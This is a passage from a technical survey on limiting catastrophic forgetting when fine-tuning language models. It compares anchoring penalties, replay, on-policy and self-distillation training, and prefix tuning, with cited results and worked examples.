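Their alternative, CPO, uses no old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved the most (2.5% to 10% of each weight matrix, depending on the model) and penalizes moving them later. The idea is that reinforcement learning tends to move weights with high Fisher information the furthest, so movement can stand in for importance. On the 4B model, CPO ended at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, the GRPO variant it builds on. Marking random weights instead gave 56.2%. CPO also had much lower KL divergence on earlier tasks' prompts.

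CPO cannot protect the reference model in a single fine-tune, because it doesn't mark any weights for protection until the first task ends. Kumar and colleagues adapted it by splitting one run into three parts and penalizing changes to the weights from one part to the next. In the worst case, the model still lost 64.7% of its score on an old benchmark.

A KL penalty does not always prevent forgetting in supervised training either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on news-style and biomedical documents. With a KL penalty toward the original model, instruction following, mathematics and coding declined roughly as much as with plain fine-tuning. The skills that had improved most from base model to chat model declined most, with a correlation of about 0.9. Using LoRA often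 reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less.

KL divergence worked better when it replaced the ordinary training loss. In DiSC, the frozen original model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The tuned model learns to give the same probabilities without having read the beginning, which forces it to learn the contents. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by over 25. DiSC kept both drops under 5 points and learned more from the documents.

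### Random tokens as anchors

Old prompts avoid the conflict with learning, but they cover only the behaviors someone thought to include. Kumar and colleagues' method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), instead uses 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The original model processes these sequences once before training, and the tuned model is trained to match its predictions.

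CFA doesn't measure the match with KL, which treats every token as unrelated to every other. It uses the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, where tokens with similar uses tend to lie close together. Each output distribution becomes a single point, the probability-weighted average of the embeddings $e_v$:

$$\mu(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_v p(v)\,e_v, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda\,w\,\|\mu(p_{tuned}) - \mu(p_{ref})\|^2,$$

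averaged over positions, where $d$ is the length of an embedding. The squared distance is a form of maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose "big" has the embedding (1, 0), "large" has (0.9, 0.1) and "never" has (0, 1). Ignoring the constants, moving half of the probability from "big" to "large" gives a squared distance of 0.005, while moving it to "never" gives 0.5. If "large" and "never" started out equally likely, KL would charge the same for both moves.

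The weight $w$ is the variance of $\log p_{ref}(v)$ over tokens drawn from the reference distribution. It is large where a few tokens compete and close to zero where the reference model is nearly certain or spreads its probability evenly. CFA's weighting improved retention on the benchmarks but would be a poor choice for anchors made of refusals. A two-way choice made with probability 0.999 gets only about a ninth of the weight of one made with probability 0.9, so it would bring back EWC's weakness.

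The main tests of CFA are part of the Qwen3-VL experiments behind the worst-k curve, which cover three tasks and three model sizes. The table gives each method's largest relative loss on any old benchmark. The table includes only runs that learned the new task well enough to pass a threshold based on the typical gain from reinforcement learning.

| Method | Largest loss on a benchmark | Runs counted, of 9 |
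|---|---|---|
| CFA | 9.1% | 9 |
| Same distance, real anchors | 20.2% | 9 |
| KL penalty on new-task prompts | 36.0% | 9 |
| LoRA, supervised | 38.2% | 1 |
| GSPO, no penalty | 53.2% | 9 |
| CPO | 64.7% | 5 |
| EWC | 94.1% | 8 |

Over the nine runs, CFA's worst-benchmark loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, while every method from outside the study lost at least 36% on some benchmark in at least one run. In most cases, CFA matched or beat plain reinforcement learning in accuracy on the new tasks. The researchers chose each method's settings from a sweep, using only new-task accuracy, so the table does not show how much the baselines would have kept with gentler training. They plotted the whole trade-off for navigation with the 2B model, where CFA reached 80% on navigation while keeping at least 70% on a counting benchmark, and no baseline did both.

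The real anchors were images with text from public training sets, chosen to cover five kinds of ability. They worked well in small numbers, and 320 were about as good as 2,560. Random anchors worked better than real ones, but only in larger numbers. On navigation, the worst loss was 14.6% with 320 random anchors, 8.6% with 640 and 3.5% with 1,280, compared with 14.1% with 1,280 real anchors. The number of scored tokens does not explain the difference, since 640 random anchors also beat 2,560 real ones with a similar number of tokens.

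On six further benchmarks not used in training, each kind of anchor failed to preserve some abilities. Real anchors preserved text recognition (−0.9%), which their pool covered, but scores fell by 6.5% on diagrams, which were missing from the pool. With random anchors, text recognition fell by 7.4% and diagram scores rose slightly. The real-anchor model did worst on locating buttons in screenshots, where its score fell by 29.9%. It had begun to reason step by step where the original model answered directly, and some of its answers reached the length limit. The CFA model kept the short format.

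### Does the quadratic approximation really fail?

Kumar and colleagues argue that EWC fails because training soon moves the weights outside the region where its quadratic approximation is accurate. They derived a distance from the reference weights within which the approximation is provably accurate. In a 600-step navigation run, the model crossed that limit within about 120 steps. CFA has no such limit because it computes its distance exactly at every step.

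But crossing the limit caused little error in this run. A frozen quadratic version of the CFA penalty was only about 5% too low, and the error didn't grow much. At step 60, the true value was $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ and the estimate was $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$; at step 600, they were $6.1 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. An error this small cannot explain a loss of 94%.

The researchers did not measure the error for EWC, but they regard 5% as its lower limit. The refusal example supports this view, because KL can depart from its quadratic estimate far more than an embedding distance does. EWC also ignores interactions between weights, and its importance values came from the real anchors, which may not have covered the skills that collapsed. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

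### Why gibberish can protect a skill

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the anchors. A three-layer network learned to recognize clothing in small images and then, through reinforcement learning, to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Penalizing how far the weights moved left it at about 18%. Matching the old network's outputs on real clothing images kept it at 86.6%, and matching them on random noise kept it at 86.4%.

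Random text can work as an anchor because many changes in how a network processes its inputs are visible on any varied input. A LoRA update $\sigma\,uv^\top$ responds only to the component of an input vector along $v$. The vectors from a narrow set of prompts may all be nearly orthogonal to $v$, but those from random text vary so much that some are likely to have a component along it.

Kumar and colleagues make this precise with a transfer coefficient. Let $G_{old}$ describe how strongly an old skill's outputs react to each direction of weight change, and $G_{anchor}$ how strongly the outputs on the anchors react. Over the directions $u$ in which training moves,

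$$\kappa = \max_u \frac{u^\top G_{old}\,u}{u^\top G_{anchor}\,u}.$$

For small updates, the change in the old skill's outputs is at most $\kappa$ times the anchor loss. If $\kappa = 4$ and the anchor loss is 0.001, the change is at most 0.004. If an update direction changes the skill's outputs but not the outputs on the anchors, $\kappa$ is infinite and the penalty doesn't guarantee any limit on the change.

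Computing $\kappa$ exactly is practical only in a small artificial network. There, its ranking of old skills had a correlation of 0.93 with their later loss of accuracy. That figure overstates how well $\kappa$ predicts forgetting, because the directions $u$ came from the finished training runs. With directions estimated before training, the correlation was about 0.64. In a large model, nobody knows whether random text makes $\kappa$ small or merely finite.

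Random anchors cannot prevent the forgetting that occurs when the new task has to change something an old skill depends on. The researchers call this interference and distinguish it from collateral drift, the part of an update that does nothing for the new task. Random anchors can suppress drift, but reducing interference requires either examples of the old skill or learning less of the new task. Skills close to the new task are therefore at the greatest risk. Training a text model on arithmetic with swapped operators lowered its GSM8K score from 25.5% to 13.8%, and a general-purpose anchor contains no information about which meaning of a plus sign the user wants to keep.

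### Using output anchors with an adapter

None of the CFA results comes from an adapter. The study uses LoRA only as a separate baseline, and its training code is based on that of Luo and colleagues, who update the full model, so the CFA runs very probably did too. The penalty works the same way whether training updates the full model or an adapter, because it is calculated only from the model's outputs. Adding CFA to supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to ordinary LoRA training, cut the worst loss on one medical run from 78.8% to 9.1% and kept most of the new learning.

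The benefit may be smaller for an ordinary text model. In five text-only runs, reinforcement learning alone lowered scores on the worst-affected benchmark by only 0.1% to 7.2%, so CFA had little room to help, though it reduced the largest loss to 1.7%. It is also unclear whether random anchors protect refusals that training would otherwise weaken. The experiment could not test this because one model still refused 98.3% of harmful prompts after math training without CFA, the same as before.

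It therefore makes sense to use real examples to anchor known behaviors and random text to anchor the rest. For a refusal, the anchor should be a harmful prompt followed by the reference model's own answer, with forward KL on the answer tokens. In the artificial network, an equal mix of real and random anchors led to almost as little forgetting as random anchors alone, and the network learned the new task better. Random text should come from the whole vocabulary, because in a short test, drawing only from the 16,000 most common tokens lowered the counting score by 9.5 points. In a model that also reads images, text anchors never pass through the image encoder, so any adapter there needs image anchors or should stay frozen.

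Anchors slow supervised fine-tuning more than the published timings suggest. CFA added only 11% to the time of a reinforcement-learning step because most of that step is spent generating answers, which a supervised step doesn't do. If each batch contains one anchor token for every four training tokens, the extra forward and backward passes add about 25% to the computation. Running the anchors through the model again with the adapter off, to get the reference outputs, raises this to nearly 40%, unless those outputs are already saved.

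Measuring KL on anchors held out from training helps show whether the penalty is working. If KL stays low on the training anchors but rises on held-out examples of the same behavior, the model is matching the reference only on texts it has seen, and more varied anchors will help more than a larger $\beta$. If KL is low on both and the behavior still fails in testing, the anchors probably differ from the test prompts. Averaging KL over many tokens can also hide a change in the first few words of a refusal, so it helps to record KL on those words separately.

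## Replaying old data and training on the model's own samples

Replay does much the same job as an output penalty, but without a teacher to run or probabilities to store.

### Replay through an adapter

Old and new examples pass through the same $A$ and $B$, so replay corrects the same parameters that caused the forgetting. The earlier two-dimensional projection example, with an old input $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a new input $x = (1, 0)$, shows what replay can achieve.

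Suppose the old examples require no shift for $q$ and the new ones require a full shift for $x$. Only $v = (1, -0.75)$ satisfies both, because its dot product is 0 with $q$ and 1 with $x$. The projection gave the same direction, up to scale. With replay, gradient descent can find this direction without anyone computing protected directions first. Replay is also less strict than a projection, because it lets a layer's output for an old input change as long as the old answer stays likely.

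### Finding old examples

Without the original training data, one can replay a public dataset with its own answers, or keep only the prompts and have the reference model answer them. The second option usually preserves behavior better. The average replay loss on the reference model's answers equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant, as in Learning without Forgetting, so replay is a sampled version of the forward KL penalty. Its average gradient is zero until the model starts to change. It is noisier than the full penalty because each answer is only one of many the reference model could have given.

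Replaying answers from another source starts to change the model immediately. If the reference model opens 90% of its refusals with "I can't" and a public dataset always uses "Sorry", replaying that dataset preserves the refusals but changes their wording. That may be harmless for refusals, but it matters if the wording or format must stay the same.

The reference model's answers also include its mistakes, so they are worth filtering. Discarding answers that comply with harmful requests makes the replay data slightly safer than the model itself was.

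There is no standard amount of replay. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with code labels, a 10% share of old examples restored almost all the old answers, while Thinking Machines used 30% chat data and its model still lost six points on instruction following.

### Why supervised training needs the old behavior in its data

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain mathematically why supervised training discards whatever its data leaves out. They treat a model as a mixture that produces old behavior with probability $\beta$ and new behavior otherwise. If the two never produce the same output, the loss from training only on new data is

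$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{new}\,\|\,q_{new}),$$

where $p_{new}$ is the distribution of the new data and $q_{new}$ is the model's version of it. The first term is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$, 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and zero at $\beta = 0$. Training can always lower the loss by making the old behavior rarer, even if the model represents that behavior perfectly. If a share $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behavior, the loss is lowest at exactly $\beta = \lambda$.

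Replay that makes up 5% of the data can preserve more than 5% of the old behavior. The analysis leaves out prompts, and in a language model the prompt usually indicates which behavior is appropriate. If every request for help with fraud in the training data is paired with a refusal, the best-fitting model always refuses such requests, even if they make up only 1% of the data. The overall share matters more directly when similar prompts have conflicting answers. For example, if most loan questions are answered in prose and a few replayed ones in JSON, the model will learn to use prose sometimes and JSON other times. Specifying the format in the system prompt would remove the conflict.

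For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study the reverse KL from the model to a target that contains a share $\alpha$ of old behavior. The loss is lowest when the model's own share of old behavior, $\beta$, equals $\alpha$, so the model retains the old behavior without a dataset of old examples. However, this target already includes old behavior, while the target in the supervised result contains only new behavior. Forward KL toward the same mixed target would also preserve the old behavior, as the replay result shows, so the difference in retention here comes from the target and not from the direction of the KL.

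A KL penalty toward the reference model can supply such a target. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\tau$, the best policy is proportional to $p_{ref}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$. It keeps the reference model's answers but makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Replay still helps when training uses reverse KL, because a batch of the model's own samples may contain no old behavior. If the model produces that behavior 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 samples contain none of it. Drawing 5% of the samples from old data reduces this to 2%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same.

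### Replaying successes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model forget even when the training problems never change. GRPO learns from a problem only if some sampled answers succeed and others fail, so the problems that affect the model change as it improves. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* isolates this effect by collecting successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and using them for supervised training, in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six settings and, with Qwen2.5-3B on math, raised final accuracy from 23.2% to 26.0%. These results are a good reason to spread replay examples over the whole run.

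The main experiment stored correct answers during reinforcement learning and kept training on them, with a weight of 0.1 on the replay loss. Problems with low success rates were replayed more often, since their solutions are the easiest to lose. The table shows four of the eight settings. The last two columns show forgetting, measured as the model's best success rate on each problem minus its final rate, averaged over problems.

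| Model and task | Accuracy before | RL | RL with replay | Forgetting, RL | Forgetting, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Replay reduced forgetting in seven of the eight settings. The exception was letter arithmetic, where the model forgot little under plain reinforcement learning because it stopped learning early. Replay also preserved more of the rarer solutions. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 77.3% of the math problems at least once in 64 attempts. The share fell to 68.8% after plain reinforcement learning and to 75.5% after training with replay.

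A KL penalty toward the original model worked less well on math, where it limited learning and still allowed more forgetting than replay. The penalty cannot protect what the model learns later in the run, because the original model never learned it. The experiment did not test refusals or other skills unrelated to the new task. The researchers do not describe using an adapter, and their learning rates of 0.000001 or less are typical of training all the weights.

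### Training on the model's current answers

The new examples can also cause less forgetting if the model writes the answers itself. Data is "on-policy" if it comes from the current version of the model. Reinforcement learning normally uses on-policy data, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses text from other sources.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. The supervised models learned from correct answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reinforcement learning models trained with GRPO. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, which included math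 and two safety tests.

| Model and training | Instructions | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO forgot far less in every case than those given supervised training, though the supervised models learned more of the instruction task. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on the instruction task. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also forgot little, although they usually learned less. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason for the low forgetting.

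Training data sampled from the model has to come from a reasonably recent version of it. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B learned MMLU this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting in the Qwen models and takes less compute than sampling at every step. These results are not evidence against replaying the reference model's answers to old prompts, which aims to keep those answers unchanged.

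Training on on-policy data doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also forgets when the new task is far from anything the model already does. Kumar and colleagues saw reinforcement learning cause substantial forgetting in models that read images. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model learned less, even with more epochs. Chen and colleagues mention no adapter, so they very probably trained all the weights. LoRA often reduces forgetting in supervised training, so it might narrow the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

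### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many datasets contain only examples to imitate. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The model answers a prompt without seeing the example answer.
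2. A teacher copy reads the prompt and the example answer, then assigns probabilities to each token of the model's own attempt.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the model's, so they follow a running average.

The teacher can be much better than the student even when both have the same weights. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems on its own and all of them after reading the example answers. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a supervised model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

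Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights on science questions, tool use and medical questions. SDFT learned each task better than supervised training did, and was the only method they tested that did so without a significant loss on six older benchmarks. Supervised training followed by distillation from the original model, the approach Thinking Machines had used, recovered only part of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by new-task accuracy, which may exaggerate how much forgetting supervised training must cause.

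The method also worked for teaching facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, SDFT answered 89% of questions completely correctly, compared with 80% for supervised training. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and supervised training scored 80%.

SDFT is particularly useful when a reasoning model has to learn from short answers. Supervised training on medical answers without reasoning lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

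SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised training and four times as long. It also requires a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Models sometimes pick up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher whose prompt includes a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixes this.

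With LoRA, the teacher can be a second adapter, as in *DualOPSD*, but averaging the factors of two adapters gives a different result from averaging their updates. For example, the scalar factors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an update of 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives no update. The factors usually change little enough between successive steps to keep this error small.

### Self-distillation from feedback

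Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback instead of example answers. In their method, SDPO, the model attempts a problem, and the teacher then sees an error message or one of the model's successful attempts at the same problem. The teacher reassesses every token of the original attempt. A token's training signal is

$$\log\frac{p_{teacher}(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{p_{model}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

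where $f$ is the feedback. A token that the teacher considers twice as likely gets a signal of 0.69, while one it considers half as likely gets −0.69. GRPO, in contrast, gives every token in an answer the same signal.

On recent programming problems, SDPO clearly outperformed GRPO, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The difference in forgetting was small. Average performance on four older tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

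*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result after training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on math, science, tool use and coding in sequence. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned math better than GRPO, scoring 56.4% against 44.7%. But by the end of the sequence, its math score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way toward the model at each step, SDPO collapsed after the third task.

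Forgetting was worst on tasks moderately similar to the new one. Training on math alone using SDPO with a frozen teacher lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 80.8%. Retention tests should therefore include skills similar to the new task as well as unrelated ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that sampling from the model is not enough, because training it to match the teacher may change it more than the task requires. Suppose a model solves a problem with a short answer 10% of the time and a long one 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always succeed keeps the ratio between the two, giving 25% short answers and 75% long ones. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$. If the teacher is given a short solution, training may lead the model to give only short answers. This raises the KL divergence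 to $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$ without improving accuracy, since both changes make the model solve the problem every time.

They prove that a teacher can never require less change than this minimum for the same success rate, but they have to assume that a larger KL divergence means more forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. *iSDFT* (2026) makes the related criticism that SDFT favors learning over retention because it treats the teacher as the complete target.

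The comparison in *Denser ≠ Better* was also uneven because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and high learning rates increase forgetting on their own. The learning rate cannot fully explain the forgetting, though, because frozen and fast-moving teachers gave very different results at the same rate. After math training, average accuracy was 71.8% when the teacher was updated only every ten steps, compared with 65.3% when it was updated continuously by a similar amount. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones also recovered some lost skills.

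Both SDPO studies very probably trained all the weights. For a single LoRA fine-tune, a frozen or slowly updated teacher and a low learning rate are the safest starting point.

### A mixture for 10,000 new examples

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has 10,000 questions and answers about its loan rules and wants old examples to make up 5% of the training set. It needs 526 of them, since 526 is 5% of 10,526. One reasonable division is:

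| Old prompts | Examples | Answers to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with fraud and other harm | 120 | Refusals |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 60 | Helpful answers |
| Questions the model cannot answer | 80 | Admissions of ignorance |
| Tasks with a required output format | 80 | Answers that pass a format checker |
| Arithmetic problems | 80 | Correct solutions |
| General chat | 106 | Ordinary answers |

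Before training, the reference model answers each prompt with the system prompt and sampling settings that the bank will use later. The bank removes bad answers and collects more prompts until each group is full. None of the prompts should appear in the bank's retention tests.

If old examples make up 5% of the training set, their share of the training signal can be larger or smaller, depending on answer length. If new answers average 200 tokens and old ones average 400, old examples supply 9.5% of the tokens. The refusals are 1.1% of the examples, but if they average 60 tokens, they supply only 0.3% of the tokens. Averaging the loss within each answer first gives every example equal weight, so the refusals' share of the signal is 1.1%.

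Random batches are also uneven. With 32 examples per batch, 19% would contain no old example and 69% no refusal. Putting one or two old examples in every batch solves the first problem, and rotating through the groups spreads the refusals evenly. For three epochs, preparing 1,578 old examples and using a different 526 in each epoch is better than repeating the same 526.

Some of the new answers can be on-policy. At the start of each epoch, the current model attempts all 10,000 loan questions. If it gets 6,000 right, the bank can train on those answers and on its own written answers to the other 4,000. A similar method worked for Chen and colleagues, but they did not test it with an adapter or with a mixture of sources.

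A first sweep could compare no replay with replay at 1%, 5% and 10% of the training mix. With 10,000 new examples, those shares require 101, 526 and 1,111 old examples. If only refusals get worse at 5%, adding another 120 refusal examples is a better next step than doubling every group of old examples.

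## Prefix and prompt tuning

Removing a prefix restores the original model, but old skills can still get worse while the prefix is attached. A prefix trained on several tasks in a row can also get worse at the earlier ones, since training on each new task overwrites values that the previous tasks relied on.

### How a prefix changes the output

An attention head compares a token's query vector with the keys of the tokens before it and outputs an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. A prefix adds its own keys and values to that average. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the new output is a weighted mix:

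$$h'(x) = (1-\lambda(x))\,h(x) + \lambda(x)\,h_P(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the original output, and $h_P(x)$ is what the head would produce if it attended only to the prefix. The weight $\lambda(x)$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. With query $q$, prefix keys $p_i$ and text keys $k_j$, and leaving out the usual scaling,

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{q\cdot p_i}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot p_i} + \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}.$$

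Prompt tuning is simpler. It trains vectors only at the model's input, and the model computes their keys and values in later layers. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives the same kind of mix for prompt tuning.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever one head's output has a positive component along some direction. For a short harmful request, the original component is 3 and the prefix term is −5. If the exponentiated attention scores add up to 12 for the request and 8 for the prefix, then $\lambda = 8/20 = 0.4$, and the new component is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so the model complies. A prefix term of zero would also have weakened the refusal, reducing the component to 1.8, because attention to the prefix reduces attention to the text. LoRA, by contrast, adds to a layer's output without scaling down the original output.

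If the request is ten times as long, with similar scores per token, its exponentials add up to 120, $\lambda$ is 0.0625, the component is 2.5, and the model still refuses. Retention tests should therefore include both short and long prompts. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a prefix can dominate short inputs but has little effect on long ones. It also reports that longer prefixes changed the model's attention patterns more.

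A longer prefix does not always help the new task. Li and Liang found that performance improved with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarization but only up to 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly. The shortest prefix that performs well on the task is therefore a sensible choice.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

Within one layer, a prefix cannot change which parts of the text get the most attention. If one word gets 60% of the attention and another 20%, a prefix with $\lambda = 0.4$ reduces these to 36% and 12%, and the ratio stays at three to one. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning succeeded, but prefix tuning failed because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first.

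A prefix is also less selective than a LoRA update. A rank-1 update $\sigma\,uv^\top$ has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $v$. A prefix with one position pulls the head's output toward the same vector for every input, with only the strength varying. Longer prefixes could pull different inputs in different directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input.

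These limits do not protect old behavior in a deep model. The first layer's changed output becomes the second layer's input, so attention can change from the second layer on. Wang and colleagues measured large changes in the attention patterns of language models. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix mainly brings out or combines skills the model already has. This restriction does little to protect refusals, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still have the knowledge to answer it.

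Prefix tuning may also forget little just because it learns little. In the few-shot tests in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, the new method beat LoRA by 8.1 points on average and ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4, so prefix tuning trailed LoRA by about 21 points. A longer or better-trained prefix may not close this gap. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that some tasks require changing the weights because no prompt can make the model perform them.

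### Which remedies carry over

Replay works as it does with LoRA. A KL penalty also works, using the model without its prefix as the reference. Unlike with LoRA, the penalty is not zero at the start of training, because even an untrained prefix takes some attention away from the text.

EWC can protect the values a prefix learned for one task while the prefix trains on the next. But it can't protect the behavior from before fine-tuning in the same way because, as with LoRA, that behavior is stored in the frozen weights, and the prefix has no old values to return to. Pulling the prefix back to its starting values is a poor substitute, because the model with that starting prefix already differs from the reference model.

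An exact projection has no direct counterpart, because $\lambda(x)$ is never exactly zero. The closest equivalent is a penalty on the change in the head's output,

$$h'(x) - h(x) = \lambda(x)\,\big(h_P(x) - h(x)\big).$$

In the refusal example, this change is 0.4 × (−8) = −3.2. Limiting $\lambda$ to 0.01 on harmful requests would shrink it to −0.08, as long as the prefix values did not grow to compensate. Penalizing the whole product is safer than penalizing $\lambda$ alone, because it also penalizes growth in the values and still allows attention to the prefix where that does no harm.

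### Limiting the prefix's influence

A penalty on $\lambda(x)$ for a set of protected prompts seems to be untested in language models. The closest experiments use CLIP, which matches images with captions, and build the limit into the architecture.

DIKI, the method Tang, Tian and colleagues introduce in *Mind the Interference*, computes attention to the prefix separately and adds the result to the original output, which keeps its full strength. The prefix values start at zero, so the model begins unchanged. The keys start at random because they would get no gradient if both started at zero, much like LoRA with both factors at zero. DIKI also models the image features of each training task as a bell-shaped distribution and scales down the prefix's contribution when an image is unlikely under all of these distributions.

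DIKI gives the prefix the same total weight for every token of an image. In *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting*, Jang, Kwon and Lee (2026) let the total vary between tokens, up to a maximum of one, and filter out small weights when an image looks unfamiliar. They trained CLIP on 11 image datasets in sequence and measured its accuracy on datasets it had not yet trained on, to see how much of its original ability survived. The table shows the effect of each change.

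| Version | Datasets not yet trained on | All datasets after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Prefix with a fixed total weight | 68.1 | 85.9 |
| With capped and filtered weights | 69.5 | 86.8 |
| With trained attention scores as well | 69.9 | 87.9 |

Capping and filtering the weights restored the original ability and slightly improved learning, so there was no trade-off between the two. However, the drop to be prevented was only 1.3 points, and nobody had marked particular inputs for protection.

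The trained scores in the last row address a problem that would also limit a penalty on $\lambda$. An ordinary prefix can affect inputs differently only through the model's frozen queries. In one image that Jang and colleagues examined, the similarity between relevant and irrelevant parts rose from 0.02 to 0.47 when the model turned them into queries. If old and new prompts have similar queries, a prefix can't easily get much attention from one and little from the other.

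### One prefix for several tasks

When a single prefix learns several tasks in turn, the thing to protect is what it did for the earlier ones. Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters*, do this by constraining the prefix's output and leaving its values free to change. Their method, TEA-Prompt, works on image classifiers:

1. After each task, save a copy of the prefix, along with the mean and variance of the queries for each image category.
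2. During the next task, draw ten artificial queries per old category from those statistics.
3. Compute what each prefix position contributes for these queries, using the saved prefix and the current one.
4. Penalize the squared difference, with more weight on positions that mattered for the old category.

The method needs no old images, and the saved data for 100 categories takes less than 5 megabytes. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, the penalty reduced forgetting from 3.68 to 2.68 points and raised final accuracy from 89.25% to 90.59%. Weighting all prefix positions equally gave 3.22 points of forgetting, so weighting them unequally accounts for about half of the reduction.

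Most of the full method's reduction in forgetting came from scoring how relevant each prefix position is to an image and from rebalancing the classifier after each task, rather than from the penalty. A plain shared prefix had 6.48 points of forgetting, some of which came from the classifier, since it trains along with the prefix. The gain from the penalty may be a little smaller than it looks, because Bui and colleagues chose its strength, 60, for the best final accuracy. Single runs at 50 and 70 gave 2.85 and 3.13 points of forgetting.

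The penalty also leaves $\lambda$ unconstrained. It compares how attention is divided among the prefix positions, ignoring the text. If training raises the scores of all prefix positions by the same amount, that division stays the same and the penalty remains zero, but the prefix takes more attention from the text. Including the text's scores in the comparison would fix this. Like EWC-LoRA, TEA-Prompt has no penalty during the first task, so it does not protect against forgetting in a single fine-tune.

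### Separate prompts and selection errors

The main alternative is to give each task its own prompt and choose among them when an input arrives. Four methods established this approach:

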